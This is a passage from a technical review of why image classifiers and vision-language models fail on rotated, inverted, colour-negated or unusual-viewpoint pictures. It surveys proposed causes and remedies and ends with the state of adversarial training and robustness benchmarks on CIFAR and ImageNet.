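| CIFAR-10 | Nine-layer network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Traffic signs, colour | Eight-layer network | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Traffic signs, grey | Eight-layer network | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| Traffic signs, colour | Ten people | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs, grey | Ten people | 98.0% | 96.4% |

The people matched each picture to a chart of the sign types and didn't know that some of the pictures would be negatives. Their accuracy fell by one or two percentage points, while the networks' accuracy fell to about 12%, not far above the 4% expected from guessing. Unfamiliar hues can't be the whole problem, because the networks did just as badly on grey signs, where only light and dark were reversed.

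Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better result on CIFAR-10 to its variety. Birds and cars come in many colours, so a network learns to rely less on colour, whereas all signs of one type look nearly alike. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in number of classes and kind of object. For digits, accuracy on negatives fell from 34.7% to 12.4% when the training data included shifted and mirrored copies.

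The paper calls such pictures "semantic adversarial examples", because anyone can make one without access to the classifier. The drop in accuracy is better understood as the effect of a distribution shift, because nobody searches for a worst case. The pictures still fit the usual definition of adversarial examples if someone makes them to cause an error.

### From a tilt to upside down

In an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, randomly rotating pictures by up to 30 degrees, without shifting them, lowered average accuracy by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. They didn't test larger angles, so their results don't show how accuracy changes between 30 and 180 degrees. Accuracy on upside-down pictures could be much lower than at 30 degrees, or it could partly recover after a low point near 90. It would also depend on the class, since rotation changes the appearance of a chair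 much more than that of a plate seen from above. The closest evidence comes from Abbas and Deny's tests with 3D models, where rotating objects within the picture plane reduced accuracy.

A newer test of multimodal models also rotates pictures by at most 30 degrees, but it includes flips. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered pictures in 49 ways and asked models with public weights multiple-choice questions about them. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see in a picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects. The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over nine models.

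| Change to the picture | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour negative | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour removed | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Picture removed | 46.7 | 11.9 |

The vertical flip lowered MMBench scores more than a 30-degree rotation did, and more than all but three of the 42 adjustable alterations at their strongest setting. Scores dropped less on MMMU-Pro, partly because a model can answer many of its questions without the picture. As a share of the score gained from having the picture, the vertical flip removed about 22% on MMBench and 35% on MMMU-Pro, while the colour negative removed about 22% and 12%.

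Some of these lost points may not be failures of vision. Saxena and colleagues left the questions and answers unchanged, but mirroring a picture changes what is on the left, and a colour negative changes the colour of a car. A model that described the altered picture correctly would then be marked wrong. A vertical flip also differs from a 180-degree turn, so the 10.3-point drop doesn't measure the effect of turning a picture upside down.

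### Naming the object and stating the turn

Recognising a chair in a sideways photograph is a different task from detecting that the photograph is sideways. A classifier that gave the same output at every angle could still name objects well, but its output wouldn't indicate how far the picture had been turned. A network trained only to estimate a picture's rotation doesn't identify objects.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested only the second ability. They rotated each picture counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked multimodal models to choose the angle, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows results without special prompting for 50 pictures with relatively subtle clues.

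| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

Only three people took part, and one of them co-wrote the paper, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. The subtle clues aren't the main cause either, because on a larger set of 300 mostly easier pictures, GPT-4o scored 93% at 180 degrees but only 19% at 270.

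The two abilities can differ widely. GPT-4o, for example, named about 85% of rotated objects correctly in the pose experiment by Ollikka and colleagues. This is only a rough comparison, because that test offered two possible answers instead of four.

In a follow-up test, Niu and colleagues told GPT-5 that each picture had made a quarter-turn and asked only for the direction. It was right 78 times out of 100, which suggests that its earlier scores of 41% and 59% didn't come from noticing that a picture was on its side and then guessing the direction. With four options, it often mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones. GPT-4o did have trouble with direction, answering "counter-clockwise" for 507 of 600 pictures, although half of the 600 had turned clockwise.

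Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. It raised GPT-4.1's score at 90 degrees from 63% to 88% but lowered its score at 270 from 19% to 3%. A more successful method uses the models' ability to recognise upright pictures. A program turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model about each version, subtracts the added turn from each answer and takes a majority vote. For example, if the original is turned by 270 degrees, a further 90 makes it upright. The model answers 0, and subtracting 90 gives −90, which is equivalent to 270. With this method, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at all four angles, so it could get the information it needed from the pictures. But the method takes four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known in advance.

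Training on 1,000 other photographs, each in all four orientations, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at 180 degrees to about 80%. Its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees kept fluctuating, rising at one angle as it fell at the other. When photographs could be rotated by any whole number of degrees, its estimates of the angle were off by 89 degrees on average, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4o's were off by 61. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

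## Why do unusual views defeat classifiers, and what helps?

Researchers have blamed these failures on training photographs that show too few poses, on networks with no built-in way to handle rotation, and on a reliance on texture and background. Each proposed cause suggests a remedy, but whether the remedy works is only indirect evidence about the cause, because some remedies would work whatever the cause. For example, turning a sideways photograph upright should help both a network that wasn't trained on sideways pictures and one that couldn't learn from them.

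### Too few poses in the training photographs

People usually photograph objects upright and in good light. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng et al., 2025) calls the resulting skew in internet pictures "photographer's bias". ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, but even that many pictures of the front of a school bus would not show its underside.

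Alcorn and colleagues checked whether the poses that fooled Inception-v3 were missing from ImageNet. They used AlexNet's internal features to find the most similar training photographs in each object's class. For cell phones, school buses and garbage trucks, even the five closest photographs mostly showed different poses. The check isn't conclusive, because AlexNet also fails on odd poses, so the search might have missed a match.

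They then retrained AlexNet on the ImageNet training set plus odd poses of their 30 objects. For each object, they added a new class made up of 1,300 renders that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. They tested the retrained network on a million random poses of each object, counting either the original label or the new one as correct. They also tested it on seven new 3D models, each from the same class as one of the 30 objects.

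| Typical share of random poses | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with confidence of at least 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with confidence of at least 0.7, new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

Retraining removed most of the errors on the training objects but barely helped with new ones. The network had learned to recognise one particular bus from below, but not buses in general. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that it had used shortcuts, because all the added pictures had a plain grey background and features unrelated to shape may have been enough to tell only 30 objects apart. They thought many more 3D models might help, but no public dataset was large and good enough at the time. The failure isn't evidence against narrow training data as the cause, because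 the added data were also narrow, with many poses but only one object per class.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) controlled the variety of views more carefully in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They arranged their pictures in grids, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One grid had five car models and five viewing ranges, each 18 degrees wide, from the front of the car to its side. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. They held back one cell in every row and column for testing. A network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognise the Thunderbird from the side.

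The total number of training pictures stayed the same as the number of combinations grew. The 3,400 car pictures, for example, allow 340 for each of 10 combinations or 170 for each of 20. Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on combinations they had never seen, but somewhat worse on new pictures of familiar ones. A more varied training set is also more likely to include views close to the test views, so Madan and colleagues ran a control in which they added the closest views first and the more distant ones later. Accuracy on unseen combinations still rose.

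They also looked for the mechanism inside the networks. A useful neuron for naming cars would respond to one model and ignore the viewpoint, so they scored each neuron on both:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

Here a is the neuron's average response to its preferred car, and b is its average response to the others. The highest and lowest responses are to the preferred car across viewpoints. Suppose a neuron averages 0.8 for the Thunderbird and 0.2 for other cars, and its response to the Thunderbird varies between 0.7 and 0.9. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8, and its combined score is the square root of their product, about 0.69. These scores rose with the number of training combinations, as did accuracy on unseen combinations.

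This is the clearest evidence that a lack of varied views causes failures, because the amount of data was constant. However, the cars turned through only 90 degrees, and none were upside down. The main measure also combined accuracy at naming the object with accuracy at naming the viewpoint, and neither always rose when measured separately.

### Shifts are easier than turns

Convolution handles shifts in position well because a filter's response moves with the pattern, and a final pooling step can combine the responses from all positions. Madan and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits placed in any of nine positions. When they removed the final pooling step, accuracy on unseen combinations of digit and position fell to the baseline.

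Ordinary filters have no built-in way to handle rotation. For example, a filter might cover a two-by-two patch, with weights of +1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. If bright pixels have the value 1 and dark ones 0, a patch with a bright top row and a dark bottom row gives a response of 2. After a quarter-turn, each row has one bright pixel and the response is 0. After a half-turn, the response is −2, which the network's next step typically sets to zero.

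Group-equivariant networks, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, solve this by applying rotated copies of every filter. With four copies, the responses to the same patch are:

| Patch | Filter as designed | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright at the top | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After a quarter-turn | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After a half-turn | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

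Turning the input moves the response from one copy to the next, so the internal features turn with the picture, a property called equivariance. Taking the largest response across the copies then gives invariance, meaning the output stays the same when the picture turns.

Four copies of a filter produce four times as many responses as one, which requires more computation. Designers can use fewer original filters to compensate, but the network then has fewer patterns to work with. Complete invariance can also discard useful information, such as the difference between a 6 and a 9.

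More fundamentally, these designs handle only rotations within the image plane. Singhal and colleagues object to using such networks for changes of viewpoint because turning an object in three dimensions reveals new surfaces, which rearranging the features of the old view can't supply. Madan and colleagues tested two equivariant designs, and both still did better on unseen combinations when their training views were more varied. The lack of built-in rotation can explain errors on sideways pictures, but at most a small part of the errors on unfamiliar 3D views.

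### Turning the picture upright first

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCal, works in three steps:

1. Make several versions of the picture, such as eight rotations.
2. Score each version for how typical it looks.
3. Classify the most typical one.

FoCal's score has two parts, and lower is better. The first part uses CLIP and is lower when a picture matches one label much better than the average label. A simplified version subtracts the best match from the average match. If an upright picture has a best match of 0.30 and an average match of 0.15, its score is 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. If a sideways copy has a best match of 0.22 and the same average, its score is −0.07, so the upright picture scores better. The second part uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. FoCal adds noise to each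 version and measures how well the generator can identify the added noise, which should be easier for typical pictures.

The method produces the same set of rotated versions whichever version it starts from, so it always gives the classifier the same lowest-scoring version. This makes the classifier's answer consistent, but the answer may still be wrong because the classifier may misread that version.

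On three datasets of small pictures, FoCal matched or beat PRLC, a rival method that uses networks trained specifically to straighten pictures. On ImageNet, which was new to PRLC's networks, FoCal led by up to 11 percentage points. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 pictures in eight orientations, a small network scored 72% after training on rotated copies, 72.1% with FoCal instead, and 73.2% with both. For flat rotations, then, training on rotated examples can help an ordinary network about as much as straightening the picture.

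For 3D views, FoCal uses a generative model called TRELLIS to build a 3D object from a single picture. It renders this object from all around at 30-degree intervals and chooses among the renders. Accuracy on the worst views of a large set of 3D models rose from 12.0% to 62.0%. Singhal and colleagues also tested frames from real videos. Accuracy rose by 43.8 points on frames where the classifier had given the correct label a confidence below 0.3, and by 26.8 points on frames where that confidence was below 0.5.

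These gains don't apply to ordinary pictures, because the researchers selected views that the classifier already handled badly. TRELLIS also adds information of its own, since it has to infer what the hidden sides look like. In some cases it moved objects towards a standard view even without the scoring step. But the classifier's weights never changed, so it could already recognise many of these objects from a more familiar angle. This fits the idea that the original views were too rare in its training data.

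Each version must be made, scored and classified, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of versions. The generator needs five to ten steps per version, so eight rotations take 40 to 80 steps before the final classification. Singhal and colleagues suggest running the search only when necessary, and a quick check distinguished upright pictures from rotated ones with 95% accuracy. Someone must also decide in advance which kind of change to undo.

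### Texture and background

A classifier that recognises a cat mainly by its fur may not have learned what a cat's body looks like from different sides. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested this reliance on texture by making pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The shape score is

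shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, chose texture over shape in 70% to 80% of these conflicts, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). People generally rely more on shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seriously criticizes the test's pictures and scoring. The 1,280 pictures combine 160 shape images with 48 texture images from 16 broad classes, and the method of combining them often left one cue much clearer than the other. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape correctly only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. The score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers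 gets the same 0.8 as one with 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 source images, from which they made clearer pictures of shapes and textures. They scored each network by the reciprocal of the rank it gave the correct label, so first place counts as 1 and second as 1/2. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Every version they tested of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two larger families of model, preferred shape. The old test had detected a significant shape preference in only one of the three OpenCLIP models.

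Background texture also distorted the old shape scores. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removing only the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

Some newer training methods seem to change the preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance during training made networks rely less on texture and more on shape when tested on conflict pictures made from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet.

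None of these experiments rotated the objects, so they don't establish that texture reliance causes pose failures. It is the least well supported of the proposed causes. A surface pattern can even help a classifier recognise a rotated object, as it may have done for the soccer balls that Inception-v3 recognised from almost every side. The closest indirect evidence comes from networks trained to resist pixel attacks. On the old test, they showed a stronger shape preference than networks trained specifically to use shape, yet they did poorly on ImageNet-V+, the set of views chosen to fool classifiers. On Kim and colleagues' test, their preference did not change significantly, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

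Background can't explain why Inception-v3 misclassified objects in random poses. Alcorn and colleagues used plain backgrounds for both upright and random poses, and the model recognised the upright objects well. In natural photographs, though, an unusual setting can add to the difficulty, as results on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in the wrong rooms suggest.

### What larger datasets have changed

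Abbas and Deny compared 38 networks and found that a very large training set helped with unusual poses much more than routine alterations to the training pictures did. Larger training sets usually include more odd views, so this comparison can't separate the effect of having more pictures from the effect of having more varied ones.

CLIP copes well with drawings and other changes of style but much less well with changes of viewpoint, despite its 400 million training pictures. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) added 4.6 million captioned pictures showing objects from many sides, about 1% of the original number. They rendered 24,495 virtual objects from 100 random viewpoints each and added frames from videos of real objects. They used another model to write the captions. Because that model also misread odd views and might call a couch a bed, they gave it the correct category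 for each object.

One training method finds the views of an object that the model represents least like the others, then trains the model to represent them more like the rest. It updates only small added components, which limits the computation needed and helps preserve the model's existing abilities. For three sizes of CLIP, average accuracy rose by 9.6, 10.2 and 8.9 points on viewpoint tests, but fell by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points on tests of style changes and similar shifts.

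Such a large gain from so few pictures suggests that variety of viewpoint matters more than the number of pictures. But some of the gain may come from overlap between the training and test objects. The training pictures included a collection called IM3D, and one of the viewpoint tests, ImageNet-V+, seems to use the same 3D models.

More data hasn't removed the effect of viewpoint. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, even leading encoders such as DINOv3 typically did worse on views further from the reference views.

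### Training on the worst views

Random views are an inefficient way to fill the gaps if a classifier already handles many of them. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan and colleagues instead searched for the views that cause the most trouble and trained on those. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), solves a problem with two opposing parts:

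minimise over weights [ maximise over views (average loss + λ × spread of the views) ]

The inner part looks for a varied set of bad views, and the outer part adjusts the network to classify them correctly. The procedure is:

1. Build a neural radiance field for each 3D object, as in ViewFool but with a faster version. The IM3D collection has 1,000 objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and one in ten is for testing only.
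2. Search for bad views of every training object. The search has 15 centres instead of ViewFool's one.
3. Draw pictures from these views. Half the time, use the bad views found for another object in the same class, since a view that hides the identity of one sofa tends to hide that of others.
4. Train the network on the new pictures and ordinary ImageNet photographs, in a ratio of 1 to 32.
5. Update the bad views of one object per class, then return to step 3, for 60 rounds in total.

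Sharing views between objects in step 3 is also meant to keep the network from learning to handle only a narrow range of views. Ruan and colleagues explain in a companion paper that the searches tend to settle on such a range as training goes on. The method updates one object per class because repeating every search in every round would be too slow.

The tests compared VIAT with adding renders from either common views, such as a hot dog seen from above, or random views.

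| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus renders from common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus renders from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst views rose by 50.6 points in total. Renders from common views alone added about 10 points, perhaps because the network got used to computer graphics. Random views added another 14, and searching for the worst views added 26. For the vision transformer, the same three steps added about 17, 21 and 16 points. Since the network's design stayed the same, the gains from the last two steps are strong evidence that missing views cause failures. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely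 fell.

VIAT also did far better on new objects than Alcorn and colleagues' retraining. It used nine training objects per class instead of one, and mixed them with photographs under the same class labels. But its task was easier in that the camera could tilt by at most 30 degrees, which excluded upside-down views.

The benefit was much smaller outside the rendered collection. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet and from 64.68% to 66.04% on CO3D, a set of real videos. On another set of real videos, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. VIAT's best-looking result was 75.49% on ImageNet-V+, compared with 29.37% for the best of 40 ordinary models. That result is hard to interpret because the test seems to reuse the 3D objects from VIAT's training, and VIAT's network had specialised in those 100 classes.

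Computing time is another obstacle. *Omniview-Tuning* gives a figure of around 400 hours on a graphics processor for training ResNet-50 with only 1,000 objects, which would make the method impractical for large models. Even models trained on far more data still fail on some views. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used single photographs to generate 3D changes that fooled several vision-language models, and reproduced the failures with physical objects.

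More recent work has looked for ways to adapt existing models by training fewer parameters. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When the camera moved to a new position, the robot completed 48.5% of its simulated tasks. The researchers multiplied each of the image encoder's output features by one learned number and added another, keeping the rest of the model fixed. This raised the success rate to 87.1% with only about 4,000 trained parameters. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the encoder raised it to 90.8%.

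Such a simple correction could work only if the encoder still captured most of the necessary information from the new position. The unfamiliar view had shifted the features away from the values the rest of the model was trained on. However, the method needs one human demonstration of each task in the new conditions, so it adapts a model to a particular change but doesn't prepare it for every view.

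Asking a model to reason more carefully has helped less. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), step-by-step prompting gave GPT-5 only modest gains when the camera angle changed, and these often came with worse performance from the original angle. Weaker models benefited little. Only training on the task itself consistently made a model less sensitive to the change of view.

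## How much robustness does adversarial training give?

Training on the worst views that a search can find is a variant of adversarial training, which researchers first developed against pixel attacks. In the original method, a program generates new attacks on the training pictures at every step, and the network learns from the altered pictures. The best networks trained this way still label about 75% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly when AutoAttack can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, while undefended networks score close to zero. Adversarially trained networks also make more mistakes than ordinary networks on unaltered pictures, and their robustness only partly carries over to other kinds of change.

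### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues (2017) wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ [ average of ( maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y) ) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, f(x + δ) is its output for a picture x with the change δ, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner problem is to find the attacker's most damaging change within the limit, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep the average loss over the training pictures low even after such changes. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a network of useful size, so projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate the inner maximum.

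Bartoldson and colleagues use settings typical of recent work on CIFAR-10. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures.
2. Add a random change within 8/255 to each one.
3. Run ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, against the current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures and adjust the weights once to lower it.
5. Move on to the next batch and attack it from scratch.

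The attack has to start again each time the weights change, because a perturbation tuned to the old weights may no longer be the worst one. This makes training slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step version takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times.

### Balancing clean and robust accuracy with TRADES

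The objective above counts only attacked pictures. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives unaltered pictures a term of their own:

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards the correct label on the original picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the confidences on the attacked picture are from those on the original. The attack searches for the δ that makes this divergence largest, and β sets the weight of the second term.

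Suppose there are two labels, and confidence in the correct one is 0.9 on the original picture and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With β at 1, the second term is about twice the first, and with β at 5 it is nearly eleven times as large. The second term doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that gave every picture the same confidences would reduce it to zero. Only the first term prevents training from producing such a network.

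One would expect a higher β to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried five values on a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-10:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
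| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points, as expected, but robust accuracy hardly changed and was lowest at the highest setting. Earlier work had found that a setting of 5 was best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that long led the CIFAR-10 rankings. The best setting therefore has to be found separately for each kind of network.

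### Training pictures from diffusion models

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those without resisting attacks on new ones. Since 2021, the leading groups have added pictures to the training set from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a newer diffusion model, which makes more lifelike pictures, gave more robust networks than an older one, with no photographs from outside the dataset. The best CIFAR-10 network in the paper had a robust accuracy of 70.69%.

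Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture by training the same transformer repeatedly, varying only the share of the training data drawn from 50 million generated pictures.

| Generated share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40 steps of PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

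PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy figures are somewhat high, but the differences between rows are still large. Clean accuracy of 77% without generated pictures is very poor for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, which is especially common in transformers. The results also fit the theory that robustness takes more training data than accuracy does. The classifier hardly needed real pictures in its own training when it had pictures from a generator trained on them.

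It is unclear how well these gains carry over to new pictures. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, found that the generated sets contain pictures much closer to the test pictures, as measured by a network's internal features, than the original training set does. The test pictures with the closest matches benefited most, and training on only the most similar 1% of generated pictures gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. Pan and colleagues argue that such near-duplicates arise naturally when a generator makes enormous numbers of pictures, and that the scores may therefore overstate how well the networks resist attacks on new pictures. But the generator might come equally close to other pictures of the same kind, in which case the gain would be real. Testing the networks on newly collected pictures would help settle this.

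### The standings

*VanillaBench*, a July 2026 study, compiled the scores on RobustBench, the public ranking, whose newest model dated from 2024. The table gives the leader for each dataset and limit, and higher or comparable results published elsewhere. CIFAR-100's pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
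|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | *VanillaBench* |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | *VanillaBench* |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
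| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | *VanillaBench* |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | *VanillaBench* |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Vision transformer, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

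MeanSparse, a step added after adversarial training, suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their averages. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and almost the same clean accuracy, so it is probably that network with MeanSparse added. That would explain the rise in robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leader and the transformer differ in robust accuracy by 31 of the 10,000 test pictures, but the transformer is clearly more accurate on unaltered pictures. Wu and colleagues describe their result as 3.9 points above the previous best, but they compare it with a score of 71.07%, which two networks from 2024 had already passed. An attacker can still change either network's label for about one in five of the pictures that the network would otherwise get right.

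The best ImageNet results come from outside the ranking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes a network with a billion weights trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. A fixed CLIP text encoder turned the captions into training targets. To reduce computation, training began with small images and weak attacks and ended with a short stage of larger images and stronger attacks. In a trial with a smaller transformer, running the first stage at 112 by 112 pixels instead of 224 by 224 cut the computation by three-quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points. Leaving out the second stage lowered robust accuracy from 52.5% to 39.3%.

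The newest result is slightly higher. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, presumably at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, using generated images in training. The half-point lead means little because the usual test covers only 5,000 images.

All these figures are upper bounds, so RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. Running attacks can be slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a fast graphics processor to test the leading Swin-L network on 1,000 pictures. They propose a score that takes less computation because it uses only one gradient per picture and no attacks. Without calibration against reference scores, it ranked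 pairs of models in the same order as the attacks about 84% of the time, which is good enough to screen models but not to replace attack-based testing.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes that comparison for the ranking's 186 models. The gaps below are averages in percentage points of clean accuracy.

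| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to exactly the same design | Gap to the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The headline range of 3.5 to 17.5 points comes from the first column of gaps. About half of those comparisons use a stand-in network, because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact design. The upper end seems too high. *VanillaBench* puts the leading CIFAR-100 network, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scored 95.34%. That is the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The 14.0-point gap for exact matches is a safer figure for CIFAR-100, although it covers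 only ten models.

Even the exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The ordinary scores come from other groups' training runs, and many of the CIFAR networks in the ranking were trained on extra pictures that their ordinary counterparts didn't have. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* uses the original published scores instead of those from improved training recipes. The extra pictures and the original scores probably both make the loss of accuracy on ordinary images look smaller than it is.

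The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. Some recent robust networks are nearly as accurate as their ordinary counterparts, and one ImageNet model is slightly more accurate than its own. But a small difference in accuracy can still mean many times more errors. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 0.5% of unaltered pictures wrong, while the most robust one gets 6.4% wrong, nearly 13 times as many. Someone who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that the added robustness doesn't justify the extra errors.

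### Would more computation solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more pictures could take the method. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on as many as 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came in seven levels of quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E

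N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the fit determines the other values. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training pictures. B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures. E was 0.56 with one of the best generators and 0.48 with hypothetical perfect pictures. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

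The formula implied that earlier groups had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, while the previous leader, with 267 million weights and the same training computation, reached 70.69%. As computation increases, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at roughly the same rate if the images are good, but more of the extra computation should go into a larger network if they are poor.

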